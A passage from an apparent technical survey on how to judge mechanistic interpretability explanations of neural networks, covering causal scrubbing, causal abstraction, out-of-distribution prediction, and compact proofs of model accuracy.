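They also ran a control on the third account in the table. When they replaced the first-layer head's contribution to the two counting heads with its output on a random input, the network still recovered 84%, compared with 88% under the account. The difference is larger than the sampling error, but the claim about what this head passes on contributes only four of the 88 points.

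The baseline makes these percentages look better than they are. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered on this scale. The full account recovers 72%, and the scrubbed network's loss is more than twice that program's. The comparison is a little harsh, because the scrubbed network is still as confident as the original, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. Its accuracy of 82% beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced", but that is a modest gain given that the original network is almost never wrong.

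### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has already appeared and the text now ends in "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "Durs" and copies what followed it, "ley".

An attention head forms a query from the current token and a key from each token it could attend to. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query, and copies information, called the value, from them. In the standard account of induction, the query depends only on the current token and the value only on the attended token. The key depends on the token before the attended one, and an attention head in the first layer supplies information about that earlier token.

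Chan and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer, attention-only transformer, measuring the loss at tokens where induction tends to help. The intact network's loss was 0.160. Running its two induction heads on a different text raised the loss to 0.213, which they used as the baseline. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the published version of the study, reports that the standard account explained only 35% of the loss and the final one 89%. The revisions between these two versions show where the standard account was wrong.

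| Account | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, treat three of those heads as always attending to the current token, and scrub keys as before | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
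| Add exceptions to the rule for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Because the score for queries was low, the team looked at what else the first layer was doing. Many of its heads attend partly to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way, which the induction heads have apparently learned to use. Three heads attend to every copy of the current token, so their average attention poorly describes what they do in any one text. The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. After a curly apostrophe, for example, it tends to skip back to the word before.

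The researchers preferred a different account to the one with the highest score, 91%. That account reaches its score by leaving four heads unchanged, so it includes fewer claims about them. The last account is more specific and scores almost as well.

In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. If errors kept compounding like this, an account with 20 parts that each scored 97% would score 54% as a whole. Testing the parts one at a time can make an account look much better than it is.

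### What the scores mean

The two studies' percentages are not comparable because the studies use different baselines. Under the standard account of induction, the scrubbed loss is about 0.194, which counts as 35% recovered with the baseline loss of 0.213 but would count as 96% with a baseline of 1.

A few months after publication, a co-author commented on the Redwood Research post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation that scored 95% "basically correct", but was unsure whether the lower scores meant "mostly right" or "basically useless". He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the network.

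Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later described the main contribution of the causal scrubbing work as negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the team to stop working on it. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network. Another commenter worried that causal scrubbing sets too high a standard for counting a circuit as real.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse transformers did not meet the full causal scrubbing standard either. They met only the easier standard of mean ablation.

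### How false accounts can pass

A vague account can easily get a perfect score. For example, an account might say only that the network's output represents the right answer. The test would then swap outputs only between inputs with the same right answer, which rearranges the losses without changing their average. The account would recover 100% of the loss even if the network were often wrong, as long as the network did better than the baseline.

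The same thing happens if a part supposedly represents so much about the input that no other input in the dataset matches the reference input. The only permitted replacement is then the original activation, so the test changes nothing. A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many replacements the account allows.

Errors in an explanation can also cancel. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the score of the right token, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other parts add 3. An account that mentions only the induction head gets the total right but misses the other two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues don't expect this to happen often when the measure is the training loss, because training tends to remove parts that only do harm.

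A false account can also make the network look better than it is. In one example, the network has to guess one bit of a scrambled number and can do no better than chance. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses and averages 0.5. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. The two modes are equally common, so its overall average is 0.25.

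Now suppose the account is that the network's output represents its guess in easy mode but the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard input whose answer is 1, the test may substitute any hard input whose answer is 1 or any easy input on which the network guesses 1. Half the time it picks an easy one, and the network gets 10 points for a correct answer it could not have worked out. That answer came from the account, which the test used to choose the replacement. The average score for hard inputs rises from 0 to 5 and the average for easy inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

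Something similar happened in the parentheses study. Chan and colleagues made the account that scored 77% more specific by splitting what the third head reads at each position into four terms and drawing each term from a different input. The score should have fallen, but it rose to 84%. Some replacement inputs contained misleading evidence that the string was unbalanced, and mixing terms from several inputs diluted that evidence. Chan and colleagues don't consider this improvement legitimate.

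Averages can also hide an account's failures on rare inputs. Suppose a network's loss is 0.01 on every input, but on one input in 10,000 it relies on a special mechanism that the account leaves out, and scrubbing raises the loss there to 5. The average loss rises by only 0.0005. With a baseline of 0.69, the account still recovers 99.9% of the loss. Each parentheses experiment used 2,000 samples, which would have an 82% chance of missing such an input.

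Reporting the change in output for each input would reveal changes that cancel out in the average, but not a mechanism that no input in the sample triggers. Redwood chose to compare average losses because matching every output would require explaining the network's noise as well as its successes. That is a fair reason not to require a perfect match on every input, but it doesn't justify omitting the results for individual inputs.

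Chan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, in which an adversary may add details to an account, and the account passes only if no addition changes its score much. In the parentheses study, the adversary would require all four terms to come from the same input, and the score would return to 77%. But causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite the network as any other computation with the same outputs, and nobody has a general way to combine the adversary's account with the original if the two rely on incompatible rewritings. Chan and colleagues say this freedom to rewrite the network is one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

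### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction compares the network with what the proposed algorithm would do under the same change, which causal scrubbing never does. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers used an early version in 2020 to study how transformers handle negation when judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) generalized the theory and used it as a common language for many interpretability methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing.

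The basic test is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source.

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations that match one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on the base, but substitute the recorded activations.
3. Do the same in the algorithm, by running it on the base with that variable set to its value for the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

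Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source input pairs for which the network and an account of it give the same output after corresponding swaps. The XOR difference network has 16 such pairs. The table compares three accounts of the network, using swaps of the first unit's activation.

| First unit detects | Second unit detects | The network answers 1 if | Loss recovered in causal scrubbing | Interchange intervention accuracy |
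|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) | Either is active | 100% | 16 of 16 |
| (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) | Exactly one is active | 100% | 15 of 16 |
| x₂ = +1 | x₁ = +1 | Exactly one is active | −7% | 9 of 16 |

The middle account is wrong about how the network combines its two units. Causal scrubbing can't detect this because no input activates both units, and the replacements always agree with the reference about which units should be active. An interchange intervention can activate both by copying the first unit's activation from (−1, +1) into a run on (+1, −1). The output is then 2.12, so the network answers 1, but the middle account predicts 0.

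Only one of the 16 pairs reveals the error, so the false account still scores 94%. In ten of the pairs, the swap doesn't change the activation, and leaving those out lowers the score to five out of six, or 83%. The choice of pairs therefore affects this score much as the choice of baseline affects loss recovered. The definition of agreement also matters, because only the raw output can distinguish the sum account from the larger-of-two account.

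In larger networks, it is rarely obvious which activations match which variable. The Stanford AI Lab notes that researchers who test the wrong matches may miss a causal structure that exists. One solution, distributed alignment search, learns the match. It looks for a rotation of a layer's activations such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

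### When the map can be anything

In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map from network to algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task.

A small change to the difference network shows how this can happen. Suppose we add a third hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and give it a readout weight of zero, so it has no effect on any output. The unit is active only on (+1, +1). We can now build a map for the worst account in the table, in which the network first registers x₁ and x₂ separately and then compares them.

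| Input | Hidden activations | x₁ = +1? | x₂ = +1? | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 0, 0 | No | No | 0 |
| (+1, −1) | 0, 1.41, 0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | 1.41, 0, 0 | No | Yes | 1 |
| (+1, +1) | 0, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

To swap a variable, we look up the base's activations in the table, change the variable to its value for the source, and write in the activations from the row that matches the new values. For example, if the base is (+1, +1) and the source has x₂ = −1, the new values are "yes" and "no". We write in (0, 1.41, 0), and the network outputs 1, as the account predicts. This works for every pair, so an account that scored 9 of 16 now scores 100%. But the map is computing the new combination and picking activations that give the right answer, and the network still doesn't use x₁ and x₂ separately.

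The theorem assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. In the example, without the third unit, (−1, −1) and (+1, +1) would both give (0, 0), so no map could recover x₁. The theorem also assumes that choosing a layer's activations can produce any output, and that each layer has enough room for the algorithm's variables. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and the network and the algorithm must give the same answers. The theorem covers only interventions that set variables to values they take on real inputs.

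Sutter and colleagues then tried this in practice, using invertible neural networks as maps. In language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task, the maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The result is possible because the test scores the output after the map has written in new activations, so a powerful enough map can steer even an untrained model to the right name.

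The usual reply is to restrict the map, normally to linear functions. In the three-unit example, this rules out the false account. If we copy any fixed set of directions from the source's run into the base's run, the output is a number that depends on the base plus a number that depends on the source. Changing the source therefore shifts the output by the same amount for every base. Under the false account, however, changing the source from x₂ = −1 to x₂ = +1 should raise the output if the base has x₁ = −1 and lower it if the base has x₁ = +1, so no linear map gets every pair right.

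Linear maps are also preferable in general because each layer starts by applying a linear function to its input activations, so the next layer can immediately use information that lies along a direction. A map that is itself a whole neural network may decode information that the original network never uses.

But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which is not part of the definition of causal abstraction. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a correct account may fail the test. Allowing more complex maps avoids this, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. A false account can also pass with a linear map, as with the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a layer with random weights.

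Causal scrubbing avoids part of this problem because its mapping only pairs up nodes, and every replacement is an activation that the node actually produced. Allowing researchers to rewrite the network brings some of the problem back, since a complicated rewriting can have the same effect as a complicated map. With either method, researchers can guard against this by fixing the permitted maps or rewritings in advance and repeating the search on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as well, the result is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

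## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An account can pass every test on the inputs researchers used to develop it and still be wrong about others. A harder test is to use the account to predict what the network will do with new inputs before observing what it does.

### Why advance predictions count for more

Researchers can often adjust an account until it fits the results they already have. If they try 20 wrong accounts, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If they then test the account that passed on fresh data without changing it, its chance of passing by luck is 5% again. The prediction can be made after the network has been run on the test inputs, as long as the network's answers did not influence the account.

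New data is still an easy test if it resembles the training data. Training pushes a network towards the right answers on such data, so any account that gives the right answers will predict most of the network's outputs. Accounts that agree on familiar data can make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like "(()". A network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting each type of parenthesis. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind.

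Li and colleagues then tried strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as ")(". Some networks rejected most of these strings, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted nearly all. A smaller third group accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. The networks in this group can't have been using that first-character rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the negative examples.

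### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a transformer does this by running gradient descent as it reads, in effect training a small linear model on the examples and then applying that model to the final question. The proposal is easy to test because it specifies weights that give an exact prediction for any prompt.

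Suppose the prompt contains the examples x = 1 with label 2 and x = 2 with label 4, and the network must predict the label of x = 3. Gradient descent starts with the model "label = w·x" at w = 0. The loss is half the average squared error, so its slope at w = 0 is −½(1·2 + 2·4) = −5. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3, half the correct answer of 6.

An attention layer can get the same number another way. It multiplies the question's x by each example's x, which gives 3 and 6, and then by each label, which gives 6 and 24. The total is 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 3. In general, for N examples and a learning rate η, both methods predict

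(η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The constructed weights do exactly this. The key and query matrices copy only the x part of each token, the value matrix copies the label, and a final matrix multiplies by η/N. The construction also flips a sign, which the network reverses at the end. It requires linear attention, which omits the softmax, the step in ordinary attention that turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

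Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear problems, mostly with ten examples and ten input coordinates. They chose the constructed layer's learning rate by minimizing that layer's own loss on 10,000 problems, rather than fitting it to the trained layer's answers. On 10,000 validation problems, the two layers agreed almost perfectly in their predictions and in their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes with each coordinate of the question. Because each layer's prediction is linear in the question, its sensitivities are the coefficients of the rule it derived from the prompt. Comparing them therefore covers every question that could follow the same examples.

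They acknowledged that "the underlying algorithms could still be different", so they also compared weights. After correcting for differences in scale that don't affect the output, they averaged the trained and constructed weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two original layers. Averaging networks that use different methods can fail completely. For example, the average of the XOR difference and sum networks outputs zero for every input.

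### How hard the tests on unfamiliar inputs were

Von Oswald and colleagues also changed the range of the inputs after training. The trained layer and gradient descent performed equally well, and both deteriorated quickly as the range grew. For a single linear attention layer this match was close to guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the theory can predict failure. The layer multiplies three numbers from the prompt, so tripling all the inputs, which also triples the labels, multiplies its prediction by 27 whatever its weights are. Two such layers that agree at the usual scale must therefore agree, in proportion, at every scale.

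The theory could more easily have failed other tests. For example, changing only the size of the labels would expose a layer that multiplied two labels together. The trained layer still behaved like gradient descent under that change, and when the inputs came from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions. It also stayed close to gradient descent when the researchers applied it 50 times in a row, after reducing the step size of both by a quarter.

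Deeper networks didn't fit the original account as well. A network that applied the same layer twice did better than two steps of gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues proposed a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step by an amount set by one tuned number. Modelling a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer required ten extra tuned numbers. These revisions came after plain gradient descent had fallen short, so the evidence from unfamiliar inputs matters more. GD++ matched the networks well on such inputs, but less closely for deep networks with separate weights in each layer when the inputs were far outside the training range. For networks with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped large values in both the network and GD++, which limited how much the two could differ.

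### The objection from pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that these results show only that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of examples from the same family of problems they used for testing. Language models learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, and may learn from examples differently.

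One of their arguments is that LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, has far fewer near-zero entries in its key and query matrices than the 2022 construction would. In a model of that size, more than 99.99% of the construction's entries in these matrices would be zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the product of the key and query matrices affects the output. Multiplying both by the same rotation leaves the layer's behaviour unchanged but can fill half of each matrix with nonzero numbers, and rotating the token vectors as well can fill the rest. A trained model could therefore implement the construction without having sparse matrices.

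Their argument from the order of the examples is stronger. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages over them, so the gradient-descent account predicts, without any adjustable numbers, that their order can't affect the result. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied even more than after fine-tuning with common versions of gradient descent that do depend on order.

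They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using up to eight examples from each of four datasets. The most likely next words overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning also needed much more data. On the news task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. The 2022 proposal instead concerns a small linear model represented inside the transformer. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this case by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, but they couldn't search every possible set of weights. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

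### Softmax attention and accelerated descent

Later work by Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), *Softmax > Linear*, moved closer to real transformers by replacing linear attention with softmax attention and numerical labels with classes. In their task, each prompt has its own randomly placed class centres, and each point belongs to the class with the nearest centre.

They proved that a softmax layer can carry out one step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a model that compares points with a similarity function, here a bell-shaped function of distance. For a question x, the score for each class is proportional to

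Σᵢ yᵢ · exp(c xᵢ·x) / Σᵢ exp(c xᵢ·x)

where yᵢ marks the class of example i, and the constant c controls how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The step size differs from that of ordinary gradient descent, because it depends on the question and is smaller when many examples lie near it.

They chose c and one other constant by minimizing the formula's own loss, again without fitting them to the network's answers. Across 512 prompts, the trained layer and the formula gave nearly the same loss, uncertainty and probability for the right class. But some training runs produced a strategy that the formula doesn't describe, in which the layer attends to the most distant examples and rules out their classes. The main comparison therefore covers only the more common strategy, in one-layer networks on an artificial task.

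Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, studied a transformer that writes out successive estimates of a hidden linear rule, each based on the examples and its earlier estimates. The transformer learned to copy the steps of gradient descent in the first stage of training, then learned from the true rule alone in the second. Cai and Cao proved that the trained network approximates the Heavy-Ball method, which was not part of its training. This method is a faster version of gradient descent in which each step also continues part of the previous one.

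Their experiments agree with the theory, but the setting was different in several ways:

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Zero except for specified entries | Small random numbers |
| Frozen weights | One block held at zero | None |
| Earlier estimates shown in the first stage | The teacher's | The network's own |
| Training | Exact gradient in infinitely small steps | Adam, a common optimizer, on random batches |
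| Input coordinates divided by number of examples | At most 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theorem also applies only to very large problems. If we ignore its unspecified constants, guaranteeing a relative error of 10% requires more than a trillion input coordinates, but the experiments used 12 and 16. The networks still closely matched a well-tuned Heavy-Ball method, and their largest weights were in blocks the theory allows to be nonzero. Cai and Cao add that experiments strictly following the theory's setting give similar results. So the prediction held outside the conditions of the proof, but the proof can't explain why it held there.

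In two controls, networks that skipped the second stage or had no labels for the step number performed like ordinary gradient descent. This makes it less likely that just any transformer would have matched the faster method.

### Different algorithms for the same function

If two algorithms compute the same function, we cannot determine which one a network uses by testing its outputs, however unusual the inputs are. Shen and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms, which can reach the same result by different steps. In the worked example of in-context learning, gradient descent finds w = 1 and then multiplies it by 3. The attention layer instead adds up the labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the question, without computing w.

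Von Oswald and colleagues note that a single step of gradient descent is equivalent to kernel smoothing, an older statistical method that predicts a weighted sum of known labels. They consider this description limited because deeper networks can repeat the step to reduce a loss. That is a reasonable argument for networks with several layers, but it doesn't favour either description of a single layer. In the softmax case, the formula of Dragutinović and colleagues is also a weighted average of labels, because the unusual step size makes the weights add up to 1, so calling it gradient descent doesn't change what it predicts.

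The Heavy-Ball result raises the same problem even though the network outputs its intermediate estimates. The Heavy-Ball method uses only the two latest estimates and can change its step size at each step. In Cai and Cao's analysis, the trained network's update has a fixed step size and can use every earlier estimate. They proved that the best Heavy-Ball method gives the most accurate estimate of any method in a broad class after a given number of steps. Any other method that reaches this optimum produces the same estimates.

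Two algorithms with the same outputs can respond differently when part of the computation changes. Which one the network uses therefore matters to someone who plans to edit or retrain it, but not to someone who only wants to forecast its outputs.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such simplified versions still behave like the original on new kinds of data.

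Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and measured how well the networks predicted closing brackets. The networks were perfect on nesting patterns seen in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. The researchers then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the most recent unmatched bracket.

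One study used 1,000 training strings to find the directions along which a layer's keys and queries varied most. A simplified version of the model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original kept working but the simplified version often gave different answers. A version with eight dimensions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

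The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer distinctions that the original needed on harder strings. Those distinctions account for little of the variation on familiar data, so a simplification can explain a high share of the variance and still lose them.

Another simplification had the opposite problem, and relying on it would have led someone to overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, which is how a person might describe what the layer does. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The direction of the error therefore depends on the simplification, and a safety margin that allows only for underestimates would not cover this case.

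Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. The networks learned from Java functions, and the tests used JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original network on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and Java with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. These tests simplified one part at a time, and the researchers suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

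### Predicting a network's mistakes

An account of how a network gets answers right may not explain why it gets others wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this with GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used mean ablation to isolate circuits found by three search algorithms and the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

| Circuit | Faithfulness score | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
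|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The overall rate of agreement hides this weakness because GPT-2 makes few mistakes. In one test set, it was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts. An account that always predicted the right name would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of the prompts without predicting any of its errors.

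Mistakes tend to be close calls, which a small inaccuracy can change more easily. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, some gaps on other tasks shrank, but all the gaps on this task remained. They then searched for attention heads to add to the circuit found by hand. On the 26,000 held-out prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of GPT-2's errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding similar numbers of random heads worked less well. The original circuit had therefore left out computations that affect the model's answers. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of incompleteness as a general problem for mechanistic explanations.

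*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) uses a known mechanism to predict when a model will fail. The researchers first located a variable that a model uses to answer familiar questions, such as whether an item's price is within a given range. They then ran the model on a new question and copied the variable's activations into its runs on familiar questions. If those runs produced the model's answer to the new question, the model had probably used its usual method on that question, so they predicted that the answer was right.

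The unfamiliar questions included prices in lira instead of dollars and names from other languages. Across five tasks, the method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% on a standard measure, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. The benefit came mainly from unfamiliar questions, since on familiar ones using known mechanisms was at most slightly better than using the model's own confidence. The method has to run the model on each question, so it can flag a doubtful answer before anyone checks it but can't list in advance which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

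Li and colleagues predicted how networks would behave on unfamiliar strings without running them on those strings. They looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. But when the researchers made attention uniform, many of these networks followed the rule more closely. The most common type of head had therefore been making networks follow the rule less closely, even though its presence predicted that they would follow it.

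A feature can predict a network's behaviour without causing it, much as a symptom can reveal a disease. Li and colleagues consider such predictions useful in their own right. Their method is hard to apply to frontier models, however, because they learned which features to trust from hundreds of networks trained on the same task, and nobody has hundreds of differently trained versions of a frontier model.

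### An adversarial input built from an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues hope that understanding a model's mechanisms will reveal what triggers bad behaviour before it appears in testing. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give a small example of this from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict the next line break in fixed-width text, the model has to estimate how many characters have appeared since the last one. In their account, certain attention heads help by attending from one line break to the previous one.

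Gurnee and colleagues found that in files that record changes to computer code, these heads sometimes attended to the symbol "@@" instead, which marks a place where counting might need to restart. This suggested that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into a passage without changing the line lengths, the heads attended to it as predicted. The model had given a line break a probability of 0.79 before the insertion, but afterwards it no longer predicted one correctly.

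A control experiment inserted 180 other two-character sequences in the same positions to check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of those were also code symbols or separators. Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more, which supports the proposed mechanism. One of the sequences with a large effect had been identified from the account in advance, but the others were found only by the search.

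## Turning an explanation into a proof or an estimate

A proof can cover every possible input, while a test on new inputs covers only those someone tries, and understanding a network should make the proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a test of explanations. Running a network on every input establishes its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this soon takes too much computation as the number of possible inputs grows. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of that computation and still guarantee an accuracy close to the true one.

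The proofs by Gross and colleagues have two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on any network's weights never gives a number above that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular network. The argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They also compare the guaranteed accuracy with the true accuracy, because a proof of length zero can give the vacuous guarantee that accuracy is at least 0%.

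A mistaken explanation can't make such a proof false. It can only make the guarantee weaker or the calculation longer.

### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on a task called Max-of-4. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

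Each network has one attention head and no layers of hidden units. If we ignore two small corrections for position, its score for a candidate answer c is

score(c) = D(t₄, c) + Σᵢ aᵢ · C(tᵢ, c)

Here t₁ to t₄ are the input numbers, and aᵢ is the share of attention on the i-th number. The table C gives what the head contributes when it attends to a number, and D gives the direct effect of the last number. A third table, S, determines the attention, with aᵢ proportional to exp(S(t₄, tᵢ)). All three tables are products of the network's weight matrices.

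The explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. In the idealized network, S rises steadily with the size of the attended number, C is highest where the candidate equals the attended number, and everything else is zero. The trained networks come close to this ideal. On average, raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4 relative to the others. A number's copying score for itself is on average 21.7 points higher than for other numbers, while the entries of D are only about 2.5 in size.

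We can use these averages to see which inputs are risky. If the input contains one 60 and three 59s, the 60 gets 53.4% of the attention. It then leads 59 by 21.7 × (0.534 − 0.466), or about 1.5 points, and the direct path could reverse that lead. If the other three numbers are 58s, the 60 gets 80% of the attention and leads by about 13 points.

### From the explanation to a guarantee

The first shortcut reduces the number of inputs to check. The head averages over the numbers it attends to, so a mixture of different smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. If the network is right on every input built from a sequence's largest number, its last number and one of its other numbers, it must also be right on that sequence. That leaves at most 64³ combinations, and Gross and colleagues assume the least favourable order for each. They call this the cubic proof because the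 computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

A sub-cubic proof has to avoid even this list. It groups all the numbers that are below the largest by at least a certain gap, and assumes the worst case for the group. If a smaller number is closer to the largest than that, the proof counts the input as a failure.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
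|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path and a crude error bound | 0.0003% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But that gap is large compared with the networks' actual error rate. They are wrong on 0.08% of inputs, while the cubic proof guarantees only that they are wrong on at most 4.7%.

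Near-ties account for much of the loss in the sub-cubic proof. If the proof required the same gap, g, for every input, the share of inputs that qualify would be about ((65 − g)/64)⁴, which is 94% for a gap of two and 72% for a gap of six. The real proofs choose the gap case by case, but the calculation shows how a network that is almost always right can have a guaranteed accuracy of only 70%.

The averaging trick deals with another source of loss. Suppose one part of the network adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k varies between 0 and 10 depending on the input. The two always cancel, but if we take the worst case for each part separately, the first adds 0 and the second subtracts 10. The trick moves the average variation of one part into the other before taking the worst cases, which preserves most of the cancellation. Without it, the guarantee falls by half.

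The last proof in the table guarantees only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The networks reliably copy all but the smallest six or seven numbers, and the number of inputs that repeat a single reliably copied number is close to 57.

The same proof strategies also work for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Brute force on twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

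### Unexplained dimensionality

To measure how much understanding a proof uses, Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers that it still has to look up without explanation. They call this count unexplained dimensionality. Brute force looks up 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof uses three 64-by-64 tables and two 64-by-4 position tables, which have 12,800 entries altogether, or roughly 2¹⁴.

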